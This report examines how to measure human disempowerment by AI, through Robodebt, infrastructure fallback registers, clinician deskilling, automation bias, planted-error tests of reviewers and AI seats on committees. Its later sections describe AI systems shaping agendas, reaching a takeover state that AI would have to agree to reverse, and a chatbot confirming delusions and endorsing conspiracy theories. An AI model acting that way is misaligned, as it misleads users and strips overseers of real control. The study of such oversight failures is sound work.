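Australia's Robodebt scheme is an instructive case of automated government, although it didn't use AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to recover welfare money it believed it had overpaid. A computer compared the income people had reported every two weeks to the welfare agency with the annual income on file at the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that.

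A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half. The system would spread their annual income of A$26,000, taken from tax office records, evenly over 26 fortnights. That gives A$1,000 in each, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing and said so. The system would then count A$13,000 as undeclared income while on benefits, and the person would get a bill unless they could find payslips that might be several years old.

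Staff had previously investigated these mismatches and could ask employers for details. They managed about 20,000 reviews a year, and after automation the agency was starting about 20,000 a week. The method only required dividing by 26, which was nothing new, so progress in capability explains none of the harm. The harm came from the number of cases and the decision to remove staff from them. This is good evidence that deployment can be hazardous without any progress in capability. It also shows a problem with measures that count only AI. Such a measure would have stayed at zero throughout, while a count of all automated decisions would have jumped from almost none about three years before the scheme ended.

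The government stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful later that month. In 2020 the government said it would refund about A$720 million. It also agreed to pay compensation in two settlements, the first for A$112 million and the second, in 2025, for a further A$475 million. A royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts, and in 2023 it described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

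Several things made the reversal possible. Every debt based on averaging had the same flaw, which a lawyer could explain to a judge in a few minutes, so one woman's challenge to her debt put all the others in doubt. The agency had records of who had paid and how much, so it could refund them. The government paid benefits through other systems, so it could stop the scheme without leaving anyone unpaid. The people who fought the scheme, including legal aid lawyers, journalists and members of the appeals tribunal, didn't need it or its software for their own work.

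Even with all these advantages, Australia took years to stop the scheme. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the department didn't appeal and continued the scheme for another two and a half years.

A trained model could be harder to challenge. It might produce an error in one claim because of an old address and in another because of a gap in the claimant's work history, and neither claimant would know about the other. A ruling in the first case might not help the second. If the agency had also let its experienced staff go, it would have nobody to reopen the files, and a tribunal that relied on a similar model to summarize appeals might miss the same errors. The Australian court could order the government to stop because judges, lawyers and claimants could all work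 out what the machine had got wrong.

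## Critical infrastructure and the ability to return to human operation

Australia could stop Robodebt without leaving anyone unpaid, because other systems were paying the benefits. A water company that lets AI run its pumps can't switch the AI off unless it has another way to run them, because people will need water the same afternoon. It needs fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and equipment to run the pumps without the AI. Delegation shares don't measure this capacity, so two companies with identical shares can differ in whether they could take the work back.

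### What AI does in essential services

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. The closest thing to an official guide to AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries.

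The guide sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Some controllers inside a plant run small predictive models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. In the control room, similar models warn operators of faults, forecast repairs and recommend actions. Large language models and AI agents are mostly used further from the machinery, in the company's business systems. The examples include both established and potential uses, and don't show how many companies have adopted any of them.

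AI's most common role in critical infrastructure is probably to advise people. TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has a tool called GridOptions that recommends actions to its control-room operators, who make the decisions. Water companies use AI to pick out likely leaks from sensor readings, and engineers decide where to dig. Google's Green Light project suggests new timings for traffic lights, which city engineers can accept or ignore. During a colonoscopy, software can draw a box on the screen around a possible polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

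Software in mobile phone networks can adjust an antenna's tilt or power as traffic shifts. It needs an engineer's approval for the change in open-loop mode but makes the change alone in closed-loop mode. Google's AI for cooling its data centres began by giving operators recommendations, but carrying them out took too much effort, and by 2018 the company had let the AI control the cooling directly. Operators could still return to the ordinary controls. Also in 2018, American regulators authorised a system that checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for damage and gives a result without a specialist looking at the image.

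Nobody has published an estimate of the share of work delegated to AI in power, water, telecoms, transport control or hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration lists more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, but the list doesn't show how often hospitals use them or how often doctors follow the devices' recommendations. Any estimate would also depend on whether it included older automation, such as Copenhagen's metro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 2002.

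AI decisions would be easier to count if companies followed CISA's advice. The agency recommends that they keep an inventory of their AI components and anything that relies on them, and log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. A water company that did both could work out how many pump changes its AI made last month. But the guidance is voluntary, and suppliers increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, so a plant may be running AI that its managers have never listed.

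In December 2025, the agencies recommended limiting AI's active control of plant equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This advice is not evidence of what companies do.

### A simulated electricity grid

One company's delegation can affect everyone on the same grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, explored this with a simulation. It has two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which supply power to groups of consumers, choose how much to take. The welfare of the whole system is roughly:

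welfare = benefit of power used − cost of generating it − λ × |power used − power generated|

The last term penalises any mismatch between supply and demand, and λ is large enough that operators can't ignore it.

At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to reconsider its choice. The operator takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(T × u(a)), where u(a) is its payoff from that action and T sets how strongly it favours the best option. Operators therefore usually choose well but occasionally choose badly. AI-enabled operators can consider every possible action, while the others can consider only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, for 1,000 steps each, at several levels of adoption, ranging from one to twelve AI-enabled operators on each side of the market.

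With one operator with AI on each side, the grid moved slowly towards the best outcome. With three, it got there faster and stayed fairly stable. With six or more, it got there faster still, but more runs then slid towards a much worse state, where the welfare loss was nearly 300 times the average loss with three. An operator that can consider every action can also make a very large mistake, which the next operator to move may be unable to make up for. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, so they acted as a buffer.

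"AI" in this simulation means little more than having a wide choice of actions. The researchers based the simulation on an earlier grid model that has no AI but lets every operator weigh every action, and the same bad state appeared when they ran that model. They also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model's published results. They tested the effects of more accurate choices and more options separately, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when an operator has both, which is presumably what a company buying AI would hope for.

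The simulation therefore can't show how much AI is too much for a real grid. But it illustrates why a regulator might want a count for the whole grid as well as for each company, since the danger from the sixth adopter depended on the five before it. The size of the changes AI may make also mattered. When the researchers confined AI-enabled operators to nearby actions too, the grid settled into a stable state. The loss was about a fifth as large as in the worst state, but still much greater than with three unrestricted adopters.

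### How delegation can erode fallback capacity

Suppose a grid company lets AI balance the power in one region. Its human controllers rarely do that job anymore and get slower at it. When the company reviews the arrangement two years later, going back to human control looks riskier than before, so managers give the AI a second region. They also don't replace two controllers who retire, which leaves fewer people to train anyone new. The fall in junior hiring at Anthropic suggests that the supply of future experts could shrink early in this process.

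Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, writes this loop as an equation. C is an institution's capacity to challenge and change AI's recommendations, and D is the share of its decisions about resources that it makes without human deliberation:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

As an institution's capacity (C) falls, it delegates more (D), which makes its capacity fall faster. An agency that delegates everything and never calls on its own experts loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year and has less than half left after four years. An agency that delegates half its decisions and keeps its experts busy loses 4 percent a year and still has about two thirds left after ten years.

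Sahoo argues that once human capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than an institution will pay when AI already does the work. In the simulations, institutions reach that point after about 18 years. Formal ways to contest AI decisions delay it to about 25 years, and a separately protected budget for human expertise delays it to about 38.

Sahoo's equation is theoretical, and its rates are assumptions drawn from research on outsourcing, organisational memory and individual skills. Nobody has measured them in agencies that delegate to AI. The equation also has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can never rise, and this produces much of the decline. A real grid company can recruit controllers and make them practise. The idea of a threshold is still useful, because it describes how a company might be able to take work back easily for years and then find that it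 no longer can.

### Evidence from doctors and pilots

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI detection in late 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics then used the AI only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

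Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in 648 examinations without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI, it was 25.3 percent, so the doctors seem to have done no better than before even with its help.

The drop in detection has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors might miss more adenomas even if their skills had not declined. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination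 as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

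| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors also estimated polyp sizes themselves, and the inexperienced ones may have overestimated them.

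The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is closer to what a hospital would face just after its AI fails, and the Norwegian result to what it would face some months later.

The Polish result also casts doubt on regular practice as a way to preserve skills. After the AI arrived, those doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If their skills really slipped, switching the AI off one day a week would probably not be enough.

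AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a study of six doctors, those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. Using AI might therefore improve a hospital's ability to return to human operation at first, particularly if the hospital has many trainees.

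Airline pilots have long worked with heavy automation. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. In a later study of 126 airline pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that recent practice mattered more than total flying experience for flying a precise manual approach.

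The pilots' results are hard to apply directly to a control room, but they suggest that a test of fallback capacity should cover judgment as well as manual skill. A water company could confirm in ten minutes that its staff can still open a valve by hand, but finding out whether they know which valve to open when half the sensors are wrong would take a longer and more awkward exercise.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

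On December 23, 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that let the control rooms operate the breakers remotely, so the companies couldn't just log back in and reverse the commands. They sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

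The case shows what fallback capacity consists of, although it didn't involve AI. The breakers had manual controls, and the companies had enough people who knew how to use them and could reach the substations quickly. A company that had removed the manual controls or cut its field crews to save money would have taken much longer to restore power. The fallback was still only partial. The companies restored power the same evening, but their control rooms were not fully working more than two months later.

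Manual operation is realistic only for some functions. The Ukrainian crews had to close a limited number of breakers, most of which then needed no further attention. If an AI system coordinates 200,000 home batteries every few seconds, no number of people could take over, so the fallback has to be simpler automation or a reduced service. CISA asks companies to make sure AI-enabled processes can revert to "traditional automation or manual" operation. Traditional automation follows fixed rules, which keep more human influence than they may seem to, because people wrote them and can change them.

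### A register of functions and fallbacks

A regulator could record how prepared people are to take over a function alongside how much of it is delegated to AI. For each function, such as controlling a city's water pressure, a register would list the AI's role, whether a manual mode exists, the number of qualified staff on each shift, the date of the last drill and the time needed to restore service without the AI. Some industries already keep similar records. The American nuclear regulator sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at a power station and requires them to pass an operating test every year. British financial regulators require banks to set a limit on how long each important service can be disrupted, based on what customers could tolerate, and to test whether they can stay within it.

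Here are two invented entries for cities whose AI systems make the same share of pump changes alone:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Controlling water pressure | Controlling water pressure |
| AI's role | Acts alone in 95% of pump changes | Acts alone in 95% of pump changes |
| Manual mode | Yes, at every pumping station | Only through the AI supplier's software |
| Qualified staff per shift | 4 (3 needed) | 1 (3 needed) |
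| Last full drill | September 2026 | None since installation in 2023 |
| Time to restore service without AI | 40 minutes, measured in the drill | 3 days, estimated by the supplier |
| Water in storage | 18 hours' supply | 18 hours' supply |

If the AI fails, most residents of City A will never know, but City B will run out of water after 18 hours. It will then stay without water for more than two days, assuming the supplier's estimate of the recovery time is right. Nobody has tested that estimate, and the supplier has some incentive to understate it. A cautious regulator would record the recovery time as unknown.

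City A could become like City B without any change in its delegation share, just by skipping a few drills, cutting each shift from four qualified operators to one and giving up its manual controls as too expensive to maintain. City B could become more like City A by installing manual controls, hiring two people per shift and running a drill. Regulators would see either change in the register, but not in a count of pump changes.

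The register would be more useful if it counted people as "qualified" only when they had run the pumps without AI in the past year, in an exercise that included faulty readings. If it counted anyone who had once attended a course, it would be reassuring but nearly useless. Some drills should happen at night and without warning. If the Polish and Norwegian results are both right, people could also perform much worse in the first hour than after a week, so the drill should measure how well they do at the start.

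A hospital that turns off a useful AI system for a day as a drill may miss a cancer, and a water company that does the same may waste energy or burst a pipe. A simulator would be safer for some functions, but it can't reveal physical faults such as a rusted valve. Regulators would have to decide how often each function needs a drill, and they don't yet have much evidence on how quickly the relevant skills fade.

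Separate entries could also hide a shared weakness. Suppose thirty cities use the same supplier's AI, and each lists the same contracting firm as its emergency staff. Every entry might be accurate, but if the supplier's system failed in every city on the same day, the firm could help only two or three of them. The register should name the supplier and any outside staff so the regulator can look for overlaps.

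A complete public register would help attackers by showing which cities could not run their services without AI. The regulator could keep individual entries confidential and publish a total, such as the number of people who depend on AI-run services that have passed a full drill in the past year.

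## Whether the human who approves still decides

Suppose two architects each have AI draw floor plans. One asks for ten versions, rejects nine and reworks the last until the kitchen gets the morning sun. This gives her more say over the building than drawing two plans by hand, which is all she would have had time for. The other architect sends the client the first version without opening it. If we measure delegation by counting the drawings AI made, both architects delegated, and the first delegated more.

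Many proposed measures of disempowerment fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them, according to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. If everyone had AI write all their code, the post argues, they wouldn't necessarily have lost anything important, and many would be pleased to get so much work done.

This objection is stronger than the problems of counting, because it would apply even to a perfect count. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The radiologists delegated a good deal of work, but it is hard to see who lost influence as a result.

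The post suggests keeping adoption figures and adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also lists some more direct signs of disempowerment that researchers could look for.

### Power, predictability and self-report

The post links to a formal measure of power that Alexander Turner and colleagues developed for studying AI systems. In simplified form, the power of a position is how well somebody in that position could do, averaged over the goals they might have:

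power(s) = average over goals g of the best result achievable from s

Suppose a benefits claimant is equally likely to want a larger payment, a faster payment or a correction to her file. If she can get any of the three by talking to a clerk, her power is 1. If the agency replaces the clerk with a system that only lets her correct her file, her power falls to 1/3, however accurate the system is.

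The formula assumes that people know how to get the best result. The post gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person can in principle do anything, but they aren't very empowered. A minister with full legal authority over a benefits model that nobody understands has a milder form of the same problem.

Predictability might fill this gap. An artist who can produce the picture she had in mind has more control than one who prompts an image generator and picks the best result. A commenter on the post gives the example of a piano, which makes fewer sounds than a computer that can generate any waveform but is more useful to most composers. An agency could test predictability by having clerks write down what they expect the AI to decide before they open its draft. The results would need careful interpretation, since clerks'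 predictions could get worse because the system had become better than they are. Predicting a decision also differs from controlling it, since a claimant may know that the machine will refuse her and be unable to change that.

Asking people whether they feel disempowered is easier, but they may not know. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting an AI assistant. When the researchers made the assistant's advice faulty, people did worse than those without one. Consulting the assistant made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers.

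The post's last suggestion is to look for "rubber-stamping", where people approve whatever the AI proposes. This is the post's most useful suggestion for a delegation share, because the strict and broad versions of the share differ only in whether they count decisions that a person approves.

### Nominal and effective control

A person has nominal control of a decision if they formally approve the AI's output or can overrule it. They have effective control if they would notice a wrong output and change it. A judge who signs AI-drafted rulings has nominal control of all of them, but effective control only of those where he would have noticed and corrected a mistake. His signature on a correct draft doesn't show whether he had effective control.

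*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends that organisations test reviewers' power instead of just stating that a human is in the loop. For instance, they should set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and give reviewers the primary evidence. A judge who sees only the AI's summary of a tenant's letters could spend all afternoon on the case and still miss what the summary left out.

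A person can also be responsible in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. An agency fails this condition if it names a manager as responsible for a model that she neither understands nor can change.

Effective control also requires leaving correct outputs alone. A clerk who rejected one in ten drafts at random would catch some errors but also spoil many good decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls the right balance "appropriate reliance", which means intervening when the AI is wrong and trusting it when it works well.

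### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, researchers put serious errors into the advice provided with half the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted it, and that those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. The course didn't prevent this, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison, so we can't tell whether it helped.

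The size of the effect varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task and found a rate of automation bias below 10 percent in both groups. That rate includes only cases where people switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended, so it excludes errors that people overlooked because the AI had missed them too.

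*Augmentation or erosion?* reports much larger effects in two experiments with mammograms. In the first, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. In the second, ten British screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

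These experiments probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic. In the first, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than with systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answer. But the experiments show that experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions.

Reviewers also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

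Checking less can be sensible when the drafter is reliable, so a false reputation for reliability is dangerous. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewer was an AI model whose instructions stated the costs of checking and of mistakes. When the researchers told it that the drafter made errors in 3 percent of drafts, although the true rate was 30 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review. People may behave differently, but a benefits clerk who has seen five hundred good drafts in a row has a similar reason to check less.

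These problems predate AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers another experiment, in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Officials have also long signed letters that their deputies wrote, but then a person's judgement still affected the result.

### Override rates and review time

Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study of human agency, suggests warning signs in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). They include how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Many organisations could measure both using their existing logs.

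An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Here are two invented agencies in which clerks change the same share of drafts:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts that clerks corrected | 40 | 30 |
| Correct drafts that clerks spoiled | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions issued | 0 | 180 |

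Agency A's clerks have effective control, but Agency B's have very little. The clinicians who nearly always agreed with Nolla Health's acne system may also have had little control.

A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. They were clearly not approving them automatically, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90 percent of judges do worse than the algorithm when they overrule it. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on difficult cases, while doctors scored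 76 percent with access to it and 74 percent without.

These judges and doctors influence the outcome, so they have not been disempowered in the way a clerk who approves everything has. But if their overrides mostly make things worse, their employers will have a good argument for taking away their power to override. Override rates could also change for social reasons. People may override the AI to avoid looking lazy, or follow it to avoid looking old-fashioned, so a new manager's opinion of AI might change the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes using override rates as a safety indicator only after researchers have validated them.

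Review time has a clearer lower limit, because nobody can check a forty-page file in ten seconds. Above that limit it is less informative, and a rise in review time alone could be mistaken for programmers becoming more careful. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* quotes figures from companies that sell tools to software teams, in which the median duration of a code review rose by 441.5 percent while merges with no review rose by 31.3 percent.

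A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, shows how human approval of AI-generated code can remain widespread even when many reviewers don't fully understand what they approve. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47 percent of respondents worked at organisations that rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote. Yet 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Fifty-eight percent said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

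The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about reviewing code. The answers are also opinions. Only 22 percent said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so most of the others would have trouble checking whether their reviews work. People who distrust AI don't always check its output, either. In a survey by Sonar, which also sells code-checking tools, 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 percent always verified it before committing it.

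### Planting errors to test reviewers

A more direct test is to send reviewers outputs they should reject and count how many they approve. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a separate test in 2015, undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A benefits agency could mix incorrect drafts into its clerks' normal work, record which ones they approve, and withdraw those before they affect anyone.

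The result can correct a delegation share. Let a be the share of decisions that AI makes alone, and c the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in the rest. Then:

share of AI errors that take effect = a + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

Suppose an agency fully automates 30 percent of its decisions, AI drafts the rest for clerks to approve, and the clerks catch 40 percent of planted errors. The agency could truthfully report that a person approves 70 percent of its decisions, but people would stop only 28 percent of the AI's errors (70% × 40%). If the AI got 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, about 360 of those errors would reach claimants.

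| Planted errors that clerks catch | AI errors that take effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 30% |

The calculation assumes that errors are equally common in both groups of decisions, but an agency will usually automate the easy cases first. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of the automated cases and 10 percent of the others, the share of errors that take effect falls from 72 to 62 percent. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If clerks catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 28 to 54 percent, which would put the share of errors that take effect between 62 and 81 percent.

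A test with too many errors will make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss rare things more often. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The agency should therefore plant errors at roughly the rate at which its AI makes them. If that rate is one draft in a hundred, the agency would need 5,000 drafts to plant fifty errors.

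The kind of error matters as well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that all of them missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but an agency that plants only wrong sums won't learn whether its clerks would notice a missing doctor's letter. The systems also differed in which errors they found, which is a reason not to rely on an agent to check its own code.

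Even a well-designed test can miss the reasons an institution fails to act. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that planted errors mostly cover the failures that testers expect and can easily set up. Oversight can also fail because staff fear liability for responding to a problem, or because the organisation is slow to fix failures that reviewers correctly identified. In Robodebt, for example, the government carried on for years after a tribunal member had found the flaw.

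A better test would follow each planted error to see whether anyone corrects the decision. If clerks flag 40 percent of the errors but their supervisors act on only half of those, 20 percent of the errors are corrected. Supervisors who know about the test might act faster than usual while it runs, so the agency should also check what happened to real errors that staff reported.

### When a score counts as the decision

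European judges have had to settle who decides when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

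The EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, with exceptions such as when the person consents. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

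The judges worried that a gap in the law would keep the applicant from getting the explanation she had a right to. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had worked it out.

If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, a statistician using this approach could count those 980 refusals as automated, even though an employee entered each one. That would move them from the broad delegation share into the strict one. But the court did not set a percentage for relying "strongly" on a score, so the statistician would have to choose one.

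High agreement with the score is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the bank's staff may have examined every file and reached the same view. That makes little difference to the applicant's need for an explanation, but it matters for measuring control. Planted errors could help show whether staff are judging the files themselves. If they still refuse an applicant whose score is obviously based on somebody else's debts, the score is determining their decision.

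### Committees with AI members

Many important decisions are made by groups, which makes approval by one person a simple case. Moon and Boudreaux built their model for RAND on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint choice. Its central idea is the decisive coalition. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls a set of voters decisive if the whole group prefers one option to another whenever every voter in the set does. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being decisive.

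Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose a city's housing committee has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. Their composition changes as AI systems take seats:

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
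|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI seats, people still hold a majority, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, so the three people can pass something without AI support only if they all agree. If the two AI members always vote the same way, they need one person to join them. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the AI pair would be on the winning side seven times out of eight.

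If three AI seats always agree, the humans' votes never change the outcome. The table still lists nine mixed coalitions because it counts every possible combination of seats, regardless of how the members vote. Three seats that run on the same model might agree nearly all the time, so anyone using these metrics would need voting records as well as a list of members.

Giving AI a seat, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, is one of three pathways in the model. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the city cut the committee from five people to three, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three people to two. The third is AI agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. Suppose all five members are human, but an AI system has picked three building sites out of forty for them to consider. All ten minimal coalitions are still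 human, but none of them can choose any of the other 37 sites. Boudreaux considers this pathway the subtlest of the three, because people don't know what the AI has excluded.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The three AI members who always agree are in effect such a coalition. Boudreaux says people might be unable to reverse this state because the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

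However, the description of the end state alone also fits some harmless arrangements. For example, a jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury. The number of coalitions can therefore be interpreted only together with their size and membership.

The metrics work best where the voting rules are explicit. They are less informative about the benefits agency, where a clerk has sole authority over a claim. On paper, she is a decisive coalition of one human, even if she signs everything the AI drafts. Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation, but a minimum based only on formal authority would change nothing here, because the clerk already meets it. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to assess how AI models affect human decision-making where organisations deploy them.

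### Distorted beliefs, values and actions in chats with Claude

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

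A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, which Claude rated from none to severe. Severe potential to distort reality, as when the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot, was the most common, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The potential to distort actions is severe when, for example, a user has the AI write every message to a romantic partner and make many of their other decisions.

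Those rates are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. In some conversations, the researchers also found signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

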